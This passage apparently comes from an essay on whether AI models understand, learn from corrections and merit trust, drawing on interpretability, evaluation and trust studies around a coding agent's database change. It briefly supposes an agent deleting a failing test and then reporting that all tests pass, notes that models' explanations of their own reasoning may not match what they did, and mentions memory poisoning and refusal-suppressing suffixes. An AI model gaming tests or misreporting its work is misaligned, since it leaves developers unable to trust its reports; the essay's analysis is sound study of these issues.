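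### A diagnosis, a sum and a calendar

In larger models, the same part of the network often contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes features hard to separate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. They used it to diagram which features raised which others on the way to an answer. Because the stand-in is approximate, they then tested the diagrams by changing features in the original model.

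One test described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The experimenters asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It may have given this answer only because these terms often occur together in medical texts.

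The diagram showed a different route. The description never used the word "preeclampsia", but features for it became active, mostly because of features for pregnancy and blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis.

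This is good evidence that the answer depended on an internal diagnosis, because a direct link from the words of the case to "visual disturbances" should have been unaffected by the change. But it was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that the result doesn't justify trusting models with medical questions. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain. That is an excellent question, but the experimenters couldn't tell from the diagram whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses.

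They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. Another used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The model needed both to get 95, so someone who found only the first pathway might have wrongly concluded that the model was guessing.

The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to supply the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. According to the diagram, it added 36 to 1959, a year just before the journal began, to get 1995. When the experimenters replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model uses the feature to calculate in different contexts.

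When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the features they traced had computed the sum differently. The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do addition separately. If that is right, an agent's account of how it found every use of `full_name` may only describe how a competent programmer would have done it, so the developer shouldn't treat it as a record of what the agent did.

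Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more general mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 into February. It used the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers had expected it to count around a circle, because it represents the months in a circle.

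Much of the computation took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in one layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched those neurons off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86 percent.

They also examined month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as which month comes twenty months after October, by copying part of the model's internal state from one problem into another. In 63 percent of these transfers, the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the right month, in this case June. Someone who saw only the wrong month might have blamed the addition. Feucht and colleagues don't claim that other models work this way.

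### Explaining a rhyme scheme and breaking it

Experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues suggest the opposite. When they asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. But when it completed a poem, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then said, when asked, that those words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

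Their argument concerns what exams can show. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. More formally, let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and f the interpretation of the person taking the test. A good exam is a set of questions S with this property:

if f agrees with f\* on every question in S, and f is an interpretation a human could have, then f = f\*

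The argument depends on the condition about humans. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it can answer every question in S correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

To see how often this happens, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing counts as 1.

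These results are strong evidence that a model's ability to define a concept well is a poor guide to how well it will use it. They are weaker evidence that models differ from people, because Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of strange mistakes to argue that people would not fail in the same way. Queloz and Beckmann also object to the name "Potemkin", since a Potemkin village has nothing behind the front. GPT-4o could explain the rule and detect a violation of it, so it evidently had something behind its explanation, but it could not reliably apply that to its own writing.

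A coding agent could fail in the same way. It might state that a migration script must copy the names before deleting the old column, then write a script that deletes the column first. The developer learns more by running the script on a test database than by asking the agent to state the rule.

### The taxi model's map

A model's failures can also make it seem to have learned less than it has. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of turns, and the models had to predict the next turn. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal.

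Vafa and colleagues argue that this shows very little. They imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full. So they used harder tests. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, but the models often treated them differently. When the researchers drew the map implied by the models' routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. The models also performed far worse when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. *Large Language Models* (2024), an economics paper, uses the result to warn that accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has learned the structure of what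 it predicts.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of the city inside one of these models, which had been trained on random walks. For 99.6 percent of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the model's internals with at least 90 percent accuracy.

But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cautions that such readings can wrongly suggest a sound model of the world. Beckmann and colleagues therefore also changed the encoded position to a different corner next to the taxi's destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn from the new corner. When they inserted a random corner instead, this happened in 8 percent.

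They trace the errors to the way the model keeps track of where it is. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current corner weakens and another corner's can take over. The model then chooses a turn that is legal at the wrong corner. (Corners that allow the same turns lie close together in the model's space, so many of these mix-ups do no harm.)

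The model's failures on the test with two routes to the same corner had a similar explanation. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model represented the shared corner correctly in all of them, including 94 pairs on which it failed the test. The failures came from the later part of the ride.

Strengthening the signal for the correct corner raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent and the share of completed detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. That supports the explanation, although more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

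In the reanalysis, however, the taxi models trained on shortest routes, or on shortest routes with some random variation, did badly on the same internal tests.

| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersections identified correctly | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

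The original conclusion still looks right for the two models trained on shortest routes. They had learned the general direction of the destination but little of the map. Some of their weakness may come from short training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that the models in the original study were trained on only one pass through the data, and that performance generally takes longer to settle.

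### Present, recruited and in control

Queloz and Beckmann use cases like these to define understanding. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from *sound circuitry* for the task. This means internal structure that mirrors the relevant parts of a domain, and that would produce reliable answers if the model applied it properly. The definition has four conditions:

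- The circuitry has to be **present**. The taxi models trained on shortest routes mostly failed here.
- The case has to **recruit** it, because circuitry can lie dormant. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still answer one if an odd string of text at the end keeps its refusal mechanism from becoming active.
- The model has to recruit it **correctly**. The taxi model trained on random walks had a good map and used it, but sometimes from the wrong corner.
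- The circuitry has to be **in control** of the output. Some models contain a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible its content is. Faced with a valid argument that some apples are institutions, those mechanisms can outweigh the circuit.

The definition doesn't require one central mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury with new members each day, who read the notes left on a table and add their own. No juror sees the whole case, but the jury still delivers one verdict. They cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which twenty searches of GPT-2 found several small circuits that could each do the same task and had little in common. So if researchers find a sound circuit for a task and later see that it is inactive, they can't infer that the model is guessing, because the model may be using another circuit.

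Queloz and Beckmann also separate the *depth* of understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is. Hold is how reliably the model applies that circuitry correctly and lets it determine the output. An agent that only ever searches for the text `full_name` has shallow understanding with a firm hold, and it will miss the nightly report every time. An agent that can follow data through the whole project, but does so only on some attempts, has deeper understanding with a weaker hold.

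These problems need different remedies. If the circuitry is missing, the model needs more or better basic training. If the circuitry exists but the model doesn't use it reliably, later training may be enough, and more room for intermediate steps sometimes helps. The developer can't retrain the model, but she can run the same task several times. If the agent misses the report on every run, that suggests a lack of depth. If it finds the report on half the runs, the problem is probably hold. This is only a clue, since an agent can also find the report by luck.

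One objection to the definition is that it brings back the problem of similarity. Circuitry is sound only for some range of cases, so the doctor still has to decide whether her patient falls within it. Knowing the mechanism helps. Someone who knows that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers has a reason to expect the addition step to work for a new pair of numbers, which a list of past successes doesn't provide. But the doctor would need to know the mechanism for her kind of case, and researchers have traced very few mechanisms.

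### What a success or a failure can tell a tester

A correct answer can come from a poor method. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who happened to appear in positive or negative reviews. When the experimenters replaced a name with one associated with the opposite verdict, the classification often flipped. Testing the model on more reviews from the same collection would not have revealed the problem.

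An agent working on the schema could rely on a similar shortcut. If the shop's programmers clearly named everything that handles customers, the agent could find the right files by name without working out what the code does. It would look competent until it reached a file with a misleading name.

Failures are just as hard to interpret, because any of the four conditions could be missing. A model may also fail because it must answer at once, which limits it to a fixed amount of computation. The same model may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

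The taxi study shows how to test claims of understanding. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same internal tests to several models, and some of them failed. A defender can always say that a failed model has sound circuitry that didn't get used, but without evidence from such tests, this is only an excuse.

Under this definition, if a script destroys the customers' names because the relevant circuitry didn't control the model's output, the model did not understand what it was doing in that case, even if it understands databases in general. So the developer who says "it understands our code" can be right about most of the project but wrong about an important change.

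### Current models and code

Most of the mechanisms researchers have traced come from small or old models. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. The taxi models learned only one city. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words. By comparison, an agent changing a schema may read many thousands of words over dozens of steps.

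Findings about what a model *can* contain apply fairly well to newer models. If a small network can replace memorized sums with a general procedure, larger networks of the same type presumably can too. Queloz and Beckmann cite research suggesting that larger models generalize better, partly because they can form circuits for rare tasks that a small model would not learn. This makes it more likely that a current agent has sound circuits for an unusual database, but it isn't evidence that a particular agent does.

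Failure rates carry over much less well, because they vary greatly even among models of similar age. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. On a scale where random answers score 1, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency and o3-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.03. But when models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini had a failure rate of 0.66, against 0.46 for GPT-4o. An improvement on one measure therefore doesn't show that the gap between explaining a concept and applying it has closed.

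The internal evidence about code is modest. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of code, `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, and it correctly supplied 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed toward the answer 9, but features for the rest of the expression led the model to use 9 as an intermediate result. Queloz and Beckmann mention research on models that failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent. Both results concern short pieces of text, and following a customer's name from a database through a report is a much longer task.

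For systems that nobody can take apart in time, Queloz and Beckmann recommend tests of behavior. Like Lin, they would check that success survives changes that shouldn't matter, but they would also try unfamiliar cases and make changes that should alter the answer. The developer could do this in a copy of the project:

- Rename `full_name` to `col_17` everywhere, including the fragments in the nightly report, and give the helper functions meaningless names. The agent should still identify the same code as affected.
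- Leave the names alone but change the report so that it no longer reads the column. The agent should now say that the report is safe.
- Ask what the migration script will do to a customer who has only one name, then run it on a test database and compare.

If the agent fails when the names change, its earlier successes probably depended on the names. If it passes all three tests, she has good evidence that it follows what this code does, at least for changes of this kind. She should still score its predictions separately from its scripts, because an agent may correctly say what a script should do and then write one that does something else.

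## Does a coding agent learn from working with you?

The developer also told her colleague that the agent had learned from its mistake. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gives the usual definition for testing that claim. A program learns from experience if its measured performance on a class of tasks improves with that experience.

A sceptic about machine minds can accept this definition, because it doesn't require consciousness, understanding or a change of weights. It does require the speaker to specify the program, the tasks and the experience. Suppose another team's newsletter service also reads `full_name` from the shop's database. The agent has searched only the shop's own project and proposes to drop the column. The developer types, "Never drop a column that another service reads." That correction is E, T is database changes at this shop, and P could be the share of those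 changes that leave every other service working.

### One correction, four routes

Four different processes could improve the agent's later work, and people call all of them learning.

| Process | What changes | How long it lasts | Who controls it | What happens to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Usually the vendor | It has an effect only if it enters the training data |
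| Adaptation within a session | The context | Until the session ends or the software shortens the context | The developer and the agent's software | The agent can apply it at once |
| Notes and memory files | Text stored outside the model | Until someone edits or deletes it | The developer's team, and sometimes the agent | It comes back if the software loads the note into a later context |
| A new model release | The weights, and often the tools around them | Until the next release | The vendor | It survives only in notes, though the new model may behave this way anyway |

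Training is the clearest case of learning in Mitchell's sense, but the experience a model is trained on usually doesn't include the developer's afternoon working with the agent. She could train a model herself if its weights were public, although one sentence is very little to train on.

If the agent starts checking other services on the Monday after an update, she may wrongly think it learned from her correction. The improvement came from the vendor's work, and the same update may have made the product worse at something else. Lin recommends asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it. She can check this by opening a new session on a copy of the project and asking for a similar change.

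### Is adaptation within a session learning?

After the correction, the agent's next few scripts leave `full_name` in place. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Nested Learning* (2025) defines broadly as a model's ability to adapt to a context and learn from it. Niu, Dutta and colleagues write in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that some researchers attribute this ability to memorizing vast amounts of data, while others think models have developed a real procedure for it.

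The model may be selecting an ability it already had rather than gaining a new one. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) treat the training text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. Under this assumption, they prove that a model with fixed weights can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples in its context. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. This seems to fit the developer's correction, since programmers have written a great deal about shared databases and her sentence probably makes the model apply a precaution it had already learned in training.

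It fits less well when the context contradicts what the model picked up in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the examples label cheerful texts negative and gloomy ones positive. A model relying only on its training would still label cheerful texts positive. On a set of movie reviews, small models consistently did so, while large ones often followed the swapped labels. Across eight datasets, models frequently switched between the two behaviors.

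de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a formal definition used in learning theory. Roughly, a learner has learned a task if its error is very likely to stay below some limit, even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. The definition places no restriction on how the learner does this, so in-context learning can qualify.

De Wynter then measured how well in-context learning works in practice, using four models and nine tasks, such as checking a path through a maze. He used artificial alphabets so that the models had to rely on the examples. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the few that people often think are enough. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and it differed by as much as 31 percent between closely related tasks. In half the tasks, older methods such as decision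 trees did better than the models' average. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form.

He tested GPT-4o and older or smaller models, and left out models built for step-by-step reasoning. The developer's correction is also an English sentence about familiar things, so his percentages don't apply to her agent, but his point about unlike cases still does. Her correction mentions dropping a column, but renaming it would also break the newsletter. An agent that refuses to drop `full_name` and then renames it has learned a narrower rule than she intended.

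A waiter who remembers an order for an hour and forgets it by midnight did learn what the table wanted, though some people would say that real learning has to change the learner permanently. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) compares these two forms of learning in neural networks with two kinds of learning in people, one of which is slow adaptation by trial and error. By Mitchell's definition, a user can be right to say "it has learned not to do that" about the agent in this session, but not if she means that she can count on the agent tomorrow.

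### The employee who gets better

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that this forgetting is one of the main reasons models can't replace employees. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. Changing a model's instructions led to far less improvement.

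He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, so that no student ever learns to play. Models do improve during a session, he says. When he rewrote their bad paragraphs and showed them the result, their next suggestions were better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries don't fully solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into a summary, and afterwards it would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary omitted the reason for it. The developer could have the same problem if a summary included the plan to split the names but not the fact that the newsletter reads the old column.

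The saxophone comparison works best for skills nobody can put into words. A new programmer could follow a note saying "never drop a column that another service reads" on her first day, and Patel expects summaries to be less fragile in software because much of the work is text. His argument is stronger for the many small preferences and facts a team never writes down, such as which odd-looking code the accountant depends on.

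Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay that the gap between models and people is one of degree. He said models are worse at reliably judging whether they did something well and learn less from each experience, but are improving at both. He also thought something other than learning on the job held models back on most useful tasks, including programming. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research.

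Patel's follow-up essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that AI companies are training particular office skills into their models in advance, which suggests they expect learning on the job to stay weak. This is only indirect evidence, since the companies might simply be meeting current customer demand for those skills.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, April 2026) described reliable continual updating of models as still unsolved. Most deployed agents instead store their experience outside the model. Xu and colleagues compare this to a diary, which helps only someone who opens it at the right page, whereas a person who has absorbed a lesson can draw on it anywhere.

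They also calculate when this matters. Suppose a field has k basic concepts that combine in pairs, which makes N = k(k − 1)/2 combinations. A system with notes on n of those combinations gets these right, and on the rest it is right at most a fraction a of the time. So its overall accuracy is at most:

n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

With 20 concepts there are 190 combinations. If the model can work out 80 percent of new combinations from its notes, the notes have to cover three-quarters of all combinations, or about 143, to reach 95 percent accuracy. A system that trained its weights on the examples might need far fewer, because the number depends on how complex the underlying rule is. But if the model can already work out 95 percent of new combinations from its notes, training has no advantage in this calculation.

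The evidence on which method works better is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents did better with their reflections stored in weights than in external notes, especially on unfamiliar types of question. They also cite work in which looking up documents helped more with new facts. They acknowledge that nobody has made a fair comparison with the largest models. They propose combining both methods, keeping notes because people can inspect, correct and delete them.

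For the newsletter rule, a note should be nearly as good as training, since a current model can easily apply the sentence once it is in the context. Knowing which services read which columns is harder, but the developer can write that down too. She should also check any notes the agent saves by itself. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker's instruction can affect later sessions if it gets into an automatic memory.

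### Do instruction files help?

The most common kind of note for coding agents is a project file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the software adds to the context at the start of a session. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, report that over 60,000 public projects have one. They tested four coding agents with and without such files on 138 tasks from 12 little-known projects whose developers had written their own files, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such file. They also had agents write files for both sets of tasks.

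| File | Tasks | Average change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% | Up to 19% more |
| Written by agents | 138 | −2% | 23% more on average |
| Written by agents | 300 | −0.5% | 20% more on average |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. But the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own.

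The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Many of the files included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) instead found that agents with an AGENTS.md file produced 20 percent fewer tokens on average and finished in 130 seconds rather than 163. Much of the reduction in tokens came from a few runs that used very large numbers of them.

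In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3 percent of runs without a context file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. A study this small could miss a real effect, and Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. But when he examined runs that nearly succeeded, he found no missing fact that a context file could have supplied. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure.

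A one-line warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes seems to have changed how Claude Code worked. The agent ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times when the file containing it was always in context. Average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks, so it is only tentative evidence.

*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that these studies mostly treat each file as a whole. An average over whole files can hide the effect of one useful line, though Gloaguen and colleagues did try removing whole categories of instruction from agent-written files, and it made no difference. The studies also count a task as a success when tests of the project's own code pass. A change that broke another team's newsletter could pass all of those tests, so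 these results are little help in judging whether the developer's rule is worth writing down.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't already find in the project. By that standard, the file should include "The newsletter service reads `full_name`" but not a description of the folders. The developer can also turn the correction into a test that runs the newsletter's query on the altered test database. If the agent drops or renames the column, the test fails, even if the note wasn't in the agent's context.

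### What twenty successes are worth

A developer can learn about her agent even when the agent learns nothing from her. Suppose it has made 20 database changes for her and all of them worked. Let p be its unknown success rate, and suppose that beforehand she considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰, so she should now weight each value of p by that amount. The weighted average is her expected success rate for the next task:

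(successes + 1) / (tasks + 2) = 21/22, or about 95 percent

Now the vendor releases a new model. If she gives the old record half weight, counting it as 10 successes in 10 tasks, the figure becomes 11/12, or about 92 percent.

The average falls only slightly, but she knows much less about how reliable the agent is. With the full record, the probability that the agent's true success rate is below 90 percent is 0.9²¹, or about 11 percent. With half the record, it is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent.

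The figure of one half is only an illustration, but Khatri's results suggest that some discount is reasonable. Across the 15 tasks that both of his agents attempted, those that were hard for one agent tended to be hard for the other, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. However, six tasks were borderline for one agent but not the other. The two agents came from different companies, and successive models from one company may be more or less alike than these two were.

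The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every task, that one result doesn't affect another, and that the developer notices every failure. All three are doubtful here. If all 20 changes came after her correction in one long session, a new session without that correction has a different p. If the script cut María García López's family name to López and nobody checked, the developer has counted a failure as a success.

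Mixing unlike tasks distorts the estimate most. Suppose 18 of the 20 tasks were edits to code that spells out `full_name`, and only two were scripts that altered the database. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives 19/20, or 95 percent, for the edits and 3/4, or 75 percent, for the scripts. She has no record for scripts that touch a column another service reads, so the formula gives 1/2, the assumption she started with. She can't keep dividing the tasks, because every task is unique in some way and she would soon have no record for anything. She has to judge which differences affect how well the agent does, and de Wynter's gaps between closely related tasks suggest that this can be hard to see from outside.

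Experienced developers make this judgment informally. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares using an agent's code to relying on another team's service at a large company, where he would read the documentation and look at the code only if something broke. He found it uncomfortable to treat an AI the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model he trusted, and he trusts it only for "classes of problems that I've seen it tackle before", such as building an interface that fetches data from a database and returns it page by page. He says people can start trusting these models because they can predict what the models will do.

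This is close to what Lee and See call specificity, since he is confident in one model for one kind of job. It is also the report of one expert, who has had a lot of practice telling which problems belong together. Someone with less experience might treat all database changes as the same kind of problem, including the newsletter's column.

He also pairs his trust with habits that make up for the agent's lack of memory. He starts every session by telling the agent how to run the tests and asking it to write a failing test before the code. He starts most projects from a template, because agents closely follow the patterns they find, and one or two tests in the style he likes are enough to get more of the same. The developer could use this tendency too. If her project's scripts all check for other services before they drop anything, a new session will probably do the same, even though it hasn't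 learned anything from her.

Willison also keeps track of failures. When a model can't do something, he advises trying again six months later, because a newer model can occasionally do it. For example, models were terrible at spellchecking until about a year before he spoke, and he now has Claude proofread every blog post. After an update, the developer could repeat a few of her old successes on a copy of the database, including one involving the newsletter, before she gives the old record even half its weight.

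## Does seeing a mind in a model change how far people rely on it?

The developer might check her agent less because it has a good record with changes like this one, or because she has come to think of it as something that knows her code. Critics of mental language worry about the second reason. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that if models lead users to falsely attribute mental states to them, those users may trust them when they shouldn't.

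To test this, researchers have to separate what people report (trust), what they do (reliance), and whether that was the right thing to do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which reported trust and behavior don't match. People often say they trust a system and then don't use it, perhaps because the risk seems high. They can also rely on a system more than their reported trust would suggest. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their judgments about as much after advice from either.

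### Four outcomes of taking advice

Suppose the agent goes through 100 files and reports that each will still work after `full_name` is removed. It is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. For each file, the developer either accepts the report or rejects it and checks the file herself. The table compares three ways she might decide.

| | Accepts a correct report | Rejects a correct report | Accepts a wrong report | Rejects a wrong report |
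|---|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| She rejects most reports about unusual code | 72 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| She rejects 24 reports at random (expected result) | 61 | 19 | 15 | 5 |

She relies on the agent most in the first row, where the most broken code also gets through. She accepts 24 more reports there than in the second row, of which 8 are correct and 16 are wrong. She accepts 76 reports in both the second and third rows, so a researcher who only counted acceptances would see no difference between them, even though almost four times as many mistakes get through in the third.

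Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Calibrated trust helps but doesn't guarantee this, because a developer could know that exactly 80 percent of an agent's reports are correct and still not know which ones.

Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better. They think whether a system deserves trust matters more than whether people trust it, and they point out that companies can easily read a study of what increases trust as advice on how to increase it.

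### Competence and character

People judge AI systems on morality as well as performance. Everett and colleagues describe *performance trust*, the expectation that a system will work reliably and accurately, and *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is sincere and follows ethical norms. A meta-analysis they cite found that performance and benevolent rule-following both influence trust. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, the balance between performance and morality varied by system. Performance was the stronger indicator of trust in Google Maps, while morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones. People strongly distrust these drones because they seem less moral than soldiers, even though they might be more efficient.

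Moral trust, like trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, depends on how people perceive the system, so people can morally trust a system that has no morals. In another preprint, participants said that "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, unlike "I trust the moon". This suggests that most people don't hear such trust as a mistake, though it doesn't refute the philosophers who think it is one.

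Sincerity is probably the moral quality that matters most in a coding agent. If the agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, the developer may feel lied to and stop believing what else it writes. A single trust score wouldn't show whether she had lost faith in its skill or its honesty. One widely used questionnaire puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on the same scale.

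Everett and colleagues also think that people's trust in AI depends partly on whether it suits them, though they say this has been studied less. For example, some people may find an AI more persuasive when it gives selfish rather than altruistic advice. People are also more likely to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them less attention to spare. Self-interest and limited attention could both lead a developer who wants to go home on a Friday evening to believe that the nightly report is safe.

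### Intelligence, consciousness and advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT are more likely to take its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was on a scale from 1 to 100, then rated its capacity for ten states related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

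They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. The choices actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, which let the experimenters control how accurate the advice was. Advice-taking, the share of disagreements in which a participant switched, averaged 58 percent.

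People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. In a regression that included ratings of both its intelligence and its capacity for experience, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched to its advice about three percentage points more often. People who attributed more capacity for experience to it switched somewhat less often, though this estimate was imprecise. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.10 with taking its advice, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between people, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

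Yet among the same people, those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. A researcher with only a questionnaire would have concluded that people who see more consciousness in ChatGPT also rely on it more. But how much people said they trusted ChatGPT on this particular task did correlate with how often they switched, at 0.58.

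A correlation can't show that believing in ChatGPT's intelligence made anyone take its advice. People who know little geography might both think highly of ChatGPT and switch answers often. Or people might follow its advice for some other reason and then come to think of it as intelligent. The experiment provides a little evidence against this happening quickly, because participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence about the same whether they did so before or after the advice task.

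The missing correlation for consciousness counts against the simple claim that people who think a model is conscious follow it more, at least on factual questions. But opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Colombatto and colleagues note that people who attributed consciousness tended to attribute both intelligence and experience, which were associated with opposite behavior. They also suggest that emotions may matter more when the advice is about something like a relationship.

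Switching to ChatGPT's answers barely helped participants. They were right 62.7 percent of the time before the advice and 63.1 percent after it, because the advice was right only 62.5 percent of the time. When two equally good judges disagree about a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching was about as likely to replace a right answer as a wrong one. Participants who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT relied on it more without good reason.

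### Does changing the description change the reliance?

An experiment can show causes by randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using short videos based on Dennett's three stances. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools for particular tasks, and a third as companions with intentions. A control group watched no video.

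In the first study, with 470 people, those who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to models than everyone else did, as expected (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). They did not report more trust in what models write, and they reported less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

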